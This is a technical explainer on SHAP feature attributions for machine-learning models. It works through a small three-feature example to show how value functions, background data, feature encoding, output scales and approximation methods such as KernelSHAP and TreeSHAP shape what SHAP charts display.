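# SHAP charts and the models they explain: whether the display is faithful, and how to test it

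## Shapley values and the charts that display them

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. It gives each of the model's inputs, or features, a number for how much that feature contributed to the prediction. The numbers add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. For a loan applicant with a poor score, a short credit history might get a large negative number, partly offset by a positive number for a good income.

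*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gave SHAP its name and its usual form. The method is based on a rule for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 and which *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes as central to cooperative game theory. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) calls Shapley values the de facto standard for models that work on tables of data. People usually see the values in a chart drawn by an open-source software library, also named SHAP. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of these people have no training in machine learning.

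### Sharing out a payoff

In Shapley's setting, several players can earn money together. A function v gives the amount v(S) that each group of players S, or coalition, could secure without the others. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) uses a thought experiment to restate his answer to how much each player should get. The players arrive one at a time in random order, with every order equally likely, and each receives on arrival the amount by which the coalition's worth goes up. A player's value is the average of that payment over all the orders.

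One of his examples is a market in gloves, where a matched pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. Suppose one person owns a left glove and two others own a right glove each. A right-glove owner raises the total only by arriving second, right after the left-glove owner, which happens in one of the six possible orders. So each right-glove owner gets a sixth of a dollar, and the left-glove owner gets the remaining two thirds.

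### From players to features

A trained model can be treated as such a game, with the model as a function f that takes one value for each feature and returns one number. That number may be a price. For a yes-or-no classifier, it is often the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the predicted probability of "yes". Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and log-odds of 3 a chance of about 95 percent. A model that sorts cases into k classes returns k numbers, so each feature gets k SHAP values, one per class, as Lin and Fukuyama (2026) explain in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*.

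The features are now the players, and the amount to divide is the difference between the model's output for the case at hand and its average output. Two glove owners can trade without the third, but most models cannot run on two of their three inputs. Someone therefore has to choose how to define the model's output when only the features in S are known, and that choice is called the value function.

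A common choice is the marginal value function. It holds the known features at their values in the case being explained, fills in the others from a set of reference cases (the background data) regardless of the known values, and averages f over the completed cases. Other choices can lead to different attributions for the same prediction. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare eight choices.

With a value function in place, the SHAP value of feature i is

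$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here F is the set of all features and d is the number of features in it. S runs over every set of features that does not contain i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The square bracket holds the change in output when i joins the features in S. The fraction is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, since the features before i can be arranged in |S|! ways and those after it in (d−|S|−1)! ways. The formula is therefore the random-arrival average, with orders that give the same change in output grouped together. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016), an earlier paper that does not yet use the name SHAP for these values, also gives the formula as a plain average over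 orders.

### A model with three features

Suppose a model has three features, A, B and C, each either 0 or 1, and its log-odds output is f = A + 2AB. In the data, A and B are independent, and each equals 1 half the time. C always equals B, as it might if the same measurement had been entered in two columns. The model ignores C, which does not appear in the formula.

The background data hold four kinds of case in equal numbers. When A is 0, the output is 0, whatever B is. When A is 1, the output is 1 if B is 0 and 3 if B is 1. The average of 0, 0, 1 and 3 is 1, and this is the base value, the starting point for every explanation of this model. The case to explain is A = B = C = 1, with an output of 3. Its difference of 2 from the base value is divided among the features.

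Three features make eight coalitions. With the marginal value function, these are their values:

| Known features (each equal to 1) | Average output over the fillings | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | average of 0, 0, 1 and 3 | 1 |
| A | 1 + 2B, where B averages 0.5 | 2 |
| B | A + 2A, where A averages 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | same as with none | 1 |
| A and B | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| A and C | same as with A | 2 |
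| B and C | same as with B | 1.5 |
| A, B and C | 1 + 2 | 3 |

Some of the fillings behind the rows with C combine C = 1 with B = 0, which the marginal rule allows even though it never happens in the data.

In the formula, feature A's Shapley value is a weighted sum of the changes in output when A joins each of four coalitions. Joining the empty coalition changes the output by 1 (weight 1/3), joining B by 1.5 (weight 1/6), joining C by 1 (weight 1/6), and joining B and C by 1.5 (weight 1/3). The sum is 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/2 = 1.25. For B, the changes are 0.5 on joining the empty coalition, 1 on joining A, 0.5 on joining C, and 1 on joining A and C. With the same weights, they sum to 0.75. C never changes the output, so its value is 0.

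We can shorten the calculation because C's place in the order makes no difference, so only the order of A and B matters. If A arrives first, A adds 1 and B adds 1. If B arrives first, B adds 0.5 and A adds 1.5. Averaging the two cases gives 1.25 for A and 0.75 for B, as before.

### Why this division and no other

One could divide the 2 in plenty of other ways. Shapley's way is the only one with the following four properties:

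- Efficiency: the values sum to the whole amount, here the output minus the base value. Writers on SHAP mostly call this additivity, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity over games: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's value is the sum of that player's values in the two. This is a different property from the additivity in the first item, despite the name.

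Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value* gives Shapley's three original axioms. Dummy players need no axiom of their own because the efficiency axiom covers them. It applies to any set T that contains all the players who matter, and requires the shares of T's members to sum to v(T). Adding a dummy to T doesn't change v(T), so the dummy's share must be zero.

The properties alone determine the Shapley values in the example, without the formula. The model f is the sum of two simpler models, A and 2AB. In the first, only A matters, and the output is 1 against an average of 0.5, so A gets 0.5. In the second, the output is 2 against an average of 0.5, and A and B are interchangeable, so each gets half of the 1.5 difference, or 0.75. C is a dummy in both and gets 0. Adding the values from the two models gives 1.25 for A, 0.75 for B and 0 for C. This also shows that Shapley's rule splits an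 interaction, meaning an effect that needs both features at once, equally between them, since B's 0.75 comes entirely from its half of the 2AB term.

Of the four axioms, additivity over games is the least obvious as a requirement of fairness. It can look like a mathematical convenience, and it might seem to make the explanation of one model depend on how the method treats unrelated models. Neyman (1989) partly answers this worry in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showing that the axioms determine a game's value even if they hold only for its own subgames and the games formed by adding and subtracting those subgames.

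Peyton Young showed in 1985 that a monotonicity condition can replace this property, and Lundberg and Lee build on his result. Their 2017 theorem requires local accuracy, zero attribution for features missing from the input, and "consistency". Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other features are, the feature's attribution must not fall. They omit symmetry as redundant, but it is redundant only if the method is assumed to ignore the features' names. A rule that always credits features in the fixed order A, B, C meets all three conditions but is not Shapley's rule. In the example, it would give the features 1, 1 and 0.

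All of these results take the value function as given. They single out one way to divide the payoffs in the table above, but they do not establish whether those are the right payoffs to divide.

### Five charts

The SHAP library's charts have plenty of company. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, collected 26 charts from 20 tools, all of them for explaining single predictions of models that work on tables. Five of the SHAP library's charts matter most here. Some of them cover many cases at once, so they need the SHAP values for the other three kinds of case in the example too. The same calculation gives:

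| Case | Output | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 1, C = 1 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| A = 1, B = 0, C = 0 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| A = 0, B = 1, C = 1 | 0 | −1.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A = 0, B = 0, C = 0 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |

The bar chart is the simplest. The documentation for SHAP's *bar plot* describes a version for a single case, with one row per feature. Each bar is as long as the feature's SHAP value and extends to the right of zero if the value is positive and to the left if it is negative. Gray text next to each name gives the feature's own value. For A = B = C = 1, the chart has a bar of 1.25 for A, 0.75 for B and none for C. Given many cases, the same function draws each feature's mean absolute SHAP value, which leaves out the signs. In the example, these means are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. Neither version shows the base value.

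A waterfall chart lays the same bars end to end. SHAP's *waterfall plot* starts at the base value at the bottom, and each row moves the total to the right in red or to the left in blue until it reaches the model's output. The largest contributions are at the top. The example starts at 1, stays there for C, goes to 1.75 with B and to 3 with A. (The 1.75 is a running total, not the model's average output when B is known, which is 1.5.) Real models have more rows, but by default the library combines the smallest contributions so that no chart has more than ten. Lin and Fukuyama show a waterfall plot for a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. It ends at log-odds of −6.75, a chance of roughly one in a thousand, and the largest step by far comes from the person's lack of capital gains.

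The force plot shows all of this in a single horizontal bar. Lundberg and Lee designed it in 2016 by analogy with physical force. Each feature is a segment as wide as its SHAP value, and red segments push the output to the right of the base value while blue ones push it to the left. In the version that Collaris and colleagues describe, the red segments sit on one side of the prediction and the blue ones on the other. For A = B = C = 1, the bar is entirely red and runs from 1 to 3. The case A = 1, B = 0, C = 0 illustrates the idea better, because a red segment of 0.75 for A cancels a blue one of 0.75 for B, and the output equals the base value. An option in SHAP changes the tick labels from log-odds to probabilities, so that the 1 and the 3 on the axis become 0.73 and 0.95. To show a whole dataset, one can rotate many force plots by 90 degrees and place them side by side.

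SHAP's *beeswarm plot* also covers a whole dataset. Each feature has a row with one dot per case. A dot's horizontal position shows the SHAP value, and its color shows the feature's value, by default from blue for low to red for high. Dots that would overlap pile up vertically, so a thick patch means many cases. The library puts the feature with the largest mean absolute SHAP value on top. In the example that is A, with blue piles at −1.25 and −0.75 and red piles at 0.75 and 1.25. B has blue piles at −0.75 and −0.25 and red piles at 0.25 and 0.75. C has one pile at zero, half blue and half red.

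SHAP's *scatter plot* shows one feature, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis, its SHAP value on the vertical axis, and again one dot per case. For A, the dots form two columns, with SHAP values of −1.25 and −0.75 at A = 0, and 0.75 and 1.25 at A = 1. The spread within each column indicates an interaction, since the same value of A has different SHAP values in different cases. To find the other feature involved, the user can color the dots by a second feature. Coloring by B separates the two SHAP values in each column. Because C equals B in every case, coloring by C separates them just as well, even though the model does not use C.

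### Four steps from model to reader

Four steps separate a model from what someone believes about it after looking at one of these charts. First, an analyst chooses a definition of the attribution, including the value function and the background data. Second, software computes the values, either exactly or by approximation. Third, software plots them. Fourth, a person reads the chart and reaches a conclusion about the model.

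McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll (2020), in *Surfacing Visualization Mirages*, describe a similar chain for charts in general, from collecting and preparing the data to drawing and reading the chart. They show how a fault in one link can show up much further along. In one example, a line chart of the world's energy use falls steeply in 2012. The line falls because the chart sums the records and 2012 has far fewer of them than earlier years, a fault in the data that more careful drawing or reading would not fix. If the analyst switches from the sum to the mean, the line rises sharply instead, because the only countries left in 2012 are members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which use more energy.

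With a SHAP chart, too, any one of the four steps can fail while the other three are sound. Every kind of failure can occur with the small model.

A SHAP chart can be computed and drawn correctly and still mislead if its value function doesn't fit the analyst's question. Suppose the analyst wants to know which features a model uses, and the model uses B but not C. If C determines B in the data, and the value function fills in missing features only from cases that agree with the known ones, C gets a share of the credit. The analyst will then wrongly conclude that the model uses C.

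Even if the definition is fine, the computation can be wrong. Going through every order takes too long with many features, so software often samples a few. Two random draws have one chance in four of both putting A before B, which gives 1 for A and 1 for B instead of the correct 1.25 and 0.75. Both pairs add up to 2, so checking the sum would not catch the error.

A chart can also misrepresent correct SHAP values. For example, starting a bar chart's axis at 0.5 instead of 0 makes A's bar three times as long as B's, though A's SHAP value is only about 1.7 times B's.

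If B goes from 1 to 0, the output drops from 3 to 1, but a reader who sees 0.75 next to B may expect it to drop only to 2.25. The 0.75 is B's average contribution over coalitions, several of which do not include A, so it does not predict what happens when B changes and everything else stays the same. Collaris and colleagues make the general point that users cannot always infer from a SHAP value how the output will respond to a small change in the feature.

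SHAP's documentation contains a real case of this kind. In its waterfall chart for one person in the census data, a capital gain of 2,174 dollars sharply lowers the predicted chance of a high income. The documentation warns that a waterfall chart covers only one person and cannot show the effect of changing the capital gain, so readers cannot conclude from it that larger gains lower the prediction further. The documentation uses a scatter chart to show that effect, and in it small gains lower the predicted chance of a high income more than having no gain does.

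## What a SHAP value measures: the choice of how to leave a feature out

The eight payoffs behind the SHAP values of 1.25, 0.75 and 0 came from the marginal value function, one of several possible value functions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, calls the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice".

### Three value functions

Let x be the case to explain and x_S its values on the features in S. Let X be a case drawn at random from the background data, and write S̄ for the features outside S. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, compare versions of the SHAP value that differ only in v(S). The simplest takes every missing value from a single reference case b, the baseline:

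$$v_{\text{baseline}}(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S})$$

This version divides the difference in output between x and b among the features on which the two cases differ. For the case A = B = C = 1, each of the four possible baselines gives a different division:

| Baseline case | Its output | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0, C = 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A = 0, B = 1, C = 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 1, B = 0, C = 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
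| A = 1, B = 1, C = 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

The last row contains the marginal SHAP values. That is no accident, because the marginal version averages over baselines drawn from the background data:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

It measures how the model's output changes, on average, when someone overwrites some inputs of the background cases with the values from x and leaves the other inputs alone.

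The conditional version overwrites nothing. It averages the output over only those cases that already agree with x on the known features:

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Its question is how far the expected output moves as someone learns the values in x one at a time. Learning one value can reveal something about the others. (Many papers call the marginal version interventional and the conditional one observational.)

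In the example, C = 1 implies that B = 1, so two of the eight payoffs change. The payoff of C alone rises from 1 to 1.5, and the payoff of A and C together rises from 2 to 3. Feature A now adds 1 if it arrives first, which happens in a third of the orders, and 1.5 otherwise, so its SHAP value is 1.33. Only the earlier of B and C adds anything, and each has a SHAP value of 0.33.

So C has a bar as long as B's, although the model ignores C. As *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out, only the marginal version guarantees a zero for a feature the model does not use. The conditional version still satisfies Shapley's dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the game v rather than the model f, and C does affect v.

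A's bar has also grown, from 1.25 to 1.33, even though A is independent of the other two features. A adds more when it comes after B or C, which is more likely when both are included. If the analyst leaves C out of the explanation, the conditional values go back to 1.25 for A and 0.75 for B. A conditional SHAP value therefore depends on which columns the explanation includes, even columns the model doesn't use.

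The same thing happens with real data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict death within five years from the health records of 25,535 Americans. The model used age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the conditional explanation, body mass index got some of the credit and the other features' shares shrank.

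### True to the model or true to the data

The two versions give the same values when all features are independent, but real features rarely are. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using the conditional average, but approximated it with the marginal average because the conditional average is hard to compute. Researchers could then disagree about whether the approximation was a defect that needed fixing.

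Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. They use Judea Pearl's distinction between seeing and setting. Seeing that one input equals 1 changes what we should expect of the others, but setting it to 1 does not. Asking what a model does with an input means asking what happens to the output when we set that input.

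Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's features, which do affect one another in the real world, from the numbers that enter the program. Even if age and income are linked in the world, one can change the age field and leave the income field as it was. The only causal fact they need is that the program's inputs cause its output, so the inputs left out should keep their usual joint distribution, which is the marginal rule.

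Sundararajan and Najmi add practical objections. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and the model used three of the ten available features. The conditional version also gave nonzero values to the other seven.

Another of their examples uses the model f = 100x + y and three equally likely cases, with (x, y) equal to (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y always raises the output, yet when x = 1 the conditional SHAP value of y is about 16.1 for y = 0 and −7.9 for y = 1. The lower value of y gets the higher SHAP value because, in these data, y = 0 occurs only with x = 1.

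The conditional average also has to be estimated from data. If every value in the case being explained is unique in the data, as often happens with continuous measurements, any single feature is enough to identify the case. The first feature added then gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and because each feature comes first equally often, all the bars are equal. Analysts can treat nearby values as matching, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the bars then depend on how close values must be to count as a match. Later methods model the distribution instead. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this distribution is typically unknown, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that conditional values inherit the errors of whatever estimate replaces it.

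One objection to the marginal version is that it can feed a trained model combinations of features that never occur in its training data, and training does not determine the model's output for them. The impossible fillings in the example, with C = 1 and B = 0, are harmless because we know the formula for f.

A second model, g = A + 2AC, gives the same output as f for every case that can occur, because C always equals B. The marginal version nevertheless moves the 0.75 from B to C, while the conditional version gives both models the same SHAP values. The marginal result can be defended on the grounds that f and g are different programs, but if B were a person's sex and C a perfect stand-in for it, that difference would matter little to the people affected, since both programs would treat them the same way.

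Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The original and retrained networks made the same prediction for 98.5 percent of the data. The retrained network's marginal value for sex, averaged over the dataset, was zero, but the conditional values were similar for both networks.

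Frye and colleagues also tested explanations of why a data point is an outlier. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In ordinary points, all the features cluster around the same value, either 0 or 1. In the 1 percent that are outliers, the first five features cluster around one of these values and the rest around the other. An outlier detector learned to separate the two kinds perfectly. They counted an explanation as correct if those five features got the five largest SHAP values. A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong with very little noise in the data, and two thirds were wrong with the most noise. The conditional explanations were wrong far less often. The marginal rule mixes values from points near 0 with values from points near 1, so the points it creates are themselves outliers.

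This is good evidence that the marginal version can fail to explain why a point is unusual, but weaker evidence that it misdescribes the model, because the detector does flag those mixtures as outliers.

The choice can also reverse a bar's direction. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) computed SHAP values for a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank transactions, many of them strongly correlated. They then added up the values within groups of related features. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most in their conditional estimate and lowered it most in the marginal one.

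Numerical comparisons of the marginal and conditional versions have mostly been inconclusive, because each side measures error against its own definition. In a simulation with ten skewed features, Aas and colleagues report a mean error of 1.18 for the marginal values and 0.20 for their best conditional estimate, but they measure error against the exact conditional value. Lundberg and Lee had presented marginal values as an approximation of conditional ones, and the result does show that this approximation can be poor. Janzing and colleagues found the marginal version more accurate in linear models, but they took the true attribution to be the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which in a linear model is exactly the marginal SHAP value.

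### The purpose decides

Chen and colleagues reply to both sides that the right version depends on what the explanation is for. They have an example for each.

The first case is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. The experiment used a logistic regression, which is linear in the log-odds, to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. Each applicant's features were ranked by SHAP value, and as many as ten were then changed to their averages in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost inevitable, because setting a feature to its mean in such a model changes the log-odds by exactly the feature's marginal SHAP value. The marginal ranking therefore puts the most effective changes first, so the experiment illustrates the advantage of the marginal version more than it tests it.

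Real applicants also can't always change one feature without changing others. Someone who takes a better job may also move house. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version of Shapley values that counts a feature's effects through other features and can separate them from its direct effect. To use it, the analyst has to know at least part of what causes what in the world.

In the second example, a biologist wants to find the genes that determine how leukemia cells respond to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and give the others a coefficient of zero. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because a gene with a coefficient of zero could still get credit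 if it was correlated with a gene the lasso had kept.

An elastic net, another linear model, spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, and its marginal values did about as well as the lasso's conditional ones. Fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. A researcher interested in the data may therefore do better to change the model than the value function.

Frye and colleagues show that if a model predicts the true probabilities, its conditional payoff for a set of features is the true probability given those features alone. They checked this on survey data about drug use by training a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature agreed with its conditional SHAP value in a single model trained on all ten.

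More recent work still chooses between the versions by purpose. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) argues that the conditional version is the relevant one for asking which features carry information about the prediction in the data as they are, and that the marginal version's use of impossible inputs is a real drawback for this question.

The marginal version is the better default for someone who wants to know what the model does, because it gives no credit to a feature the model doesn't use. But when features are strongly correlated, the bars for the features it does use partly reflect the model's behavior on inputs that never occur. A conditional bar is still useful to an auditor who suspects that a model has reconstructed an excluded attribute from other features, although Chen and colleagues note that the auditor can also look for such stand-ins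 with a plain correlation analysis.

Switching to the conditional version does not make the ranking of near-duplicate features reliable either. In the example, B and C tie at 0.33 under the conditional version, so in practice small estimation errors would decide which ranks higher. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and extends the result to conditional values for pairs of features that cannot be told apart by the size of their effects.

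### Background data set the comparison

Even with the marginal version settled, the analyst has to choose the background data. Here are the marginal SHAP values for A = B = C = 1 with three different backgrounds:

| Background data | Base value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of case | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Only cases with A = 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only cases with A = 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

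In the last row A has no bar, although the output would fall from 3 to 0 if A were 0. This is because the case is compared with others that have the same value of A, so A cannot account for any difference between them.

Changing the background can also flip the sign of a SHAP value. In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the background mean. Suppose a credit model adds 0.1 to the score for each year of age. For a 30-year-old, the correct SHAP value for age is −1 if the background is customers who average 40, and +0.8 if it is students who average 22.

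*The Explanation Game* (2019) concludes that people should choose the reference cases deliberately, since these determine what the explanation compares the prediction with. An explanation might address why an applicant scored lower than the average applicant, or why she scored lower than the approved applicants. For the second question, the analyst can keep only background cases whose model output falls in a given range, which is one of the variants Oliveira e Silva and colleagues list. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving a rejected applicant a baseline that matches her on everything she cannot change. Her age then gets an attribution of zero, and the whole difference in score is attributed to features she can change.

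A lender could also use the same baseline to hide age from an audit, and the chart would look no different from one made with the applicant's interests in mind. Software often uses only a sample of the background data, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists this sampling as one reason the same prediction can receive several explanations.

### Recoding a feature

A SHAP value also depends on how the analyst encodes the feature. The 30-year-old's age gets −1 when she is compared with customers averaging 40. If the analyst groups ages and represents everyone under 50 by a median of 38, her age gets only −0.2, provided the background average stays at 40. The value shrinks because 38 is closer to that average than 30 is.

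In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) measured how much such choices matter. They used two sets of 2018 census records from Virginia. One has 46,144 people and 8 features for predicting whether a person's income is above $50,000, and the other has 25,524 people and 16 features for predicting whether a person has public health insurance. Their models were XGBoost classifiers, which add up the outputs of many decision trees.

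In one series of experiments, ages were grouped into ranges and a new model was trained on each grouping. On the income data, using five or ten ranges moved age by as many as 20 places in some people's feature rankings. Such large moves were possible because each category of a feature such as occupation had its own column. Where age had been the most important feature, it often dropped three to five places. These shifts don't show that SHAP was wrong, because a model trained on age ranges is a different model and may rely less on age.

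The other series is more troubling, because the model stayed the same and only the data given to the explainer changed. For one person in the income data, replacing the exact age with the median of one of twelve equally wide ranges moved age from first place to fifth. On the insurance data, merging White and Black people into one category reduced the apparent importance of race to nearly zero. At least 98 percent of the explanations with merged categories still added up to the model's original decision.

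Hwang and colleagues also showed that someone who wants to hide a feature can search for the grouping that hides it best. For age, the groupings found this way mostly worked better than equally wide ranges, and at least 88 percent of the explanations still agreed with the model's decision. An auditor who only checks whether the bars add up to the right decision would miss most of these cases. Comparing the inputs given to the explainer with the inputs the deployed model receives would catch them.

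### What the labels on a chart must say

The bars also depend on which scale of a classifier's output is explained. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) lists three possible outputs to explain in a logit model: the log-odds, the probability and the yes-or-no decision. The marginal SHAP values for A = B = C = 1 differ across all three. The decision in the last row is "yes" (1) if the probability exceeds 0.9 and "no" (0) otherwise.

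| Output explained | Base value | Output | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Decision | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |

Feature A counts about 1.7 times as much as feature B on the log-odds scale, 2.4 times as much on the probability scale, and exactly as much as B for the decision. Relabeling a log-odds axis with probabilities does not explain the probability, because it would put the base value at 0.73 when the average probability is 0.67.

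Aas and colleagues observe that some of the contributions to a probability can add up to less than 0 or more than 1, and that people find contributions to log-odds hard to interpret. They regard the choice between probability and log-odds as practical rather than mathematical.

The bars in a SHAP chart have a definite meaning only if the interface shows the version of the SHAP value, the background data and the output scale. In the example, this label would be enough: "Marginal SHAP values for the log-odds of 'yes', compared with all four kinds of case in equal numbers." The base value alone would not identify the version, because in the example it is 1 for both the marginal and the conditional version. A conditional chart also needs to list the features in the explanation and the method used to estimate their joint distribution. If the analyst grouped or merged any values, the label should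 include the groups and whether the model uses them.

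## How SHAP values are computed, and how far the computed values can be off

Once an analyst has chosen a value function, background data and an output scale, each feature has one correct SHAP value. Software often returns an estimate instead, because the formula needs the payoff of every coalition. Each feature can be in or out, so d features make 2^d coalitions. The example has 8, a model with 20 features has about a million, and one with 30 has about a billion. With the marginal value function, each payoff is itself an average over background cases. Explaining one prediction with 20 features and 100 background rows would take about 100 million runs of the model.

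Computing SHAP values from every coalition can be slow even with ten features. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports that explaining the predictions for 9,000 borrowers, with all 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows, took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Software therefore either estimates the values from a sample of coalitions or uses the model's internal structure. A review by Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, covers 24 algorithms of both kinds.

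### Sampling orders

Permutation sampling treats features like the players in Shapley's account, who arrive in random order. The software puts the features in a random order and starts with the background cases. Following that order, it changes one feature at a time to its value in the case being explained, and credits that feature with the resulting change in the model's average output. It repeats this with other orders and averages each feature's credits.

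In the example, a single order gives A and B credits of either 1 and 1 or 1.5 and 0.5, never the correct 1.25 and 0.75. Both pairs add up to 2 because the credits are successive steps from the base value of 1 to the output of 3, which always total 2 whatever their individual sizes.

A single order gives a value for A that is 0.25 too high or too low. The estimates are right on average, so the only error is random. With n random orders, the standard error (the typical size of the error) is 0.25/√n, or 0.025 for 100 orders. Halving it takes four times as many orders. The method works with any value function, though SHAP's software uses the marginal one when given a plain table of background data.

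SHAP's permutation explainer reduces this error by going through each order forward and then backward. A comes before B in one direction and after it in the other, so in the example a single pair of passes gives exactly 1.25 and 0.75. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that one pair is always exact if no interaction in the value function involves more than two features.

With larger interactions, one pair of orders can be far off. Mayer and Wüthrich give an example with five features, three of which interact. One pair of orders gives the fourth feature 1.48 instead of 0.60, which moves it from fourth place to second, and gives the fifth 0.34 instead of 0.78. The five estimates still add up to exactly the right total. SHAP's documentation page *Permutation explainer* says that the values, "while approximate, do exactly sum up" to the output minus the base value. The permutation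 explainer is the library's default for tabular models of any type that have too many features for exact calculation.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for the additive function that comes closest to the payoffs, with a constant φ₀ and one number φᵢ for each feature in the coalition:

$$\min_{\phi_0,\dots,\phi_d}\sum_{S\subseteq F}\pi(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

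If the sum includes every coalition, the solution is exactly the SHAP values. The weight π(S) is infinite for the empty and full coalitions because its denominator is zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that the algorithm therefore requires φ₀ to equal the base value and the other φ values to add up to the output minus the base value. As a result, KernelSHAP always satisfies additivity, whichever other coalitions it uses.

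With three features, the other six coalitions each have weight 1/3, and the best fit is 1.25 for A, 0.75 for B and 0 for C. The fit is not exact. For A alone, the fitted function gives 2.25, while the payoff is 2.

With many features, the software fits the function to a sample of coalitions. Suppose the sample in the example contained only A alone and B alone. Their payoffs, 2 and 1.5, are above the base value by 1 and 0.5, so A gets 1 and B gets 0.5. The values must add up to 2, so C gets the remaining 0.5 even though the model doesn't use it. Permutation sampling always gives C zero, because C's step is zero in every order. Pairing also prevents the error in this example. If the sample includes the complement of each coalition (B with C, and A with C), the fit gives the correct values for all three features.

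KernelSHAP normally targets the marginal version. Its random error also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and any bias disappears as the sample grows. Neither sampling method is always better. In Mayer and Wüthrich's ten-feature example, a pair of orders gave a more accurate estimate than a pair of coalitions but needed ten times as many payoffs, and KernelSHAP was more accurate for the same amount of computing. Chen and colleagues compared estimators on tree models, for which they could calculate the exact values. KernelSHAP with pairing converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, methods that devoted more of their samples to features whose contributions varied a lot did best.

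The default settings can matter more than the choice of method. According to SHAP's documentation, KernelSHAP by default uses 2,048 samples plus two per feature, and since version 0.47 it keeps only ten features. In a model with 30 features, at least 20 therefore have no bar in the chart, however much they contribute to the prediction. Drawing more samples does not correct this error, and the additivity check does not detect it.

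### TreeSHAP

Models made of decision trees allow a much faster calculation. A tree sends each case through a series of questions to a leaf, which holds the output. A leaf's contribution to the SHAP values depends only on the features along the path to it. TreeSHAP, which has two modes, adds up these contributions over the leaves and then over the trees, without sampling any coalitions.

The interventional mode calculates marginal SHAP values exactly for the background data it uses. Its running time grows with the number of background rows. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 rows, but *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) points out that the implementation uses at most 100.

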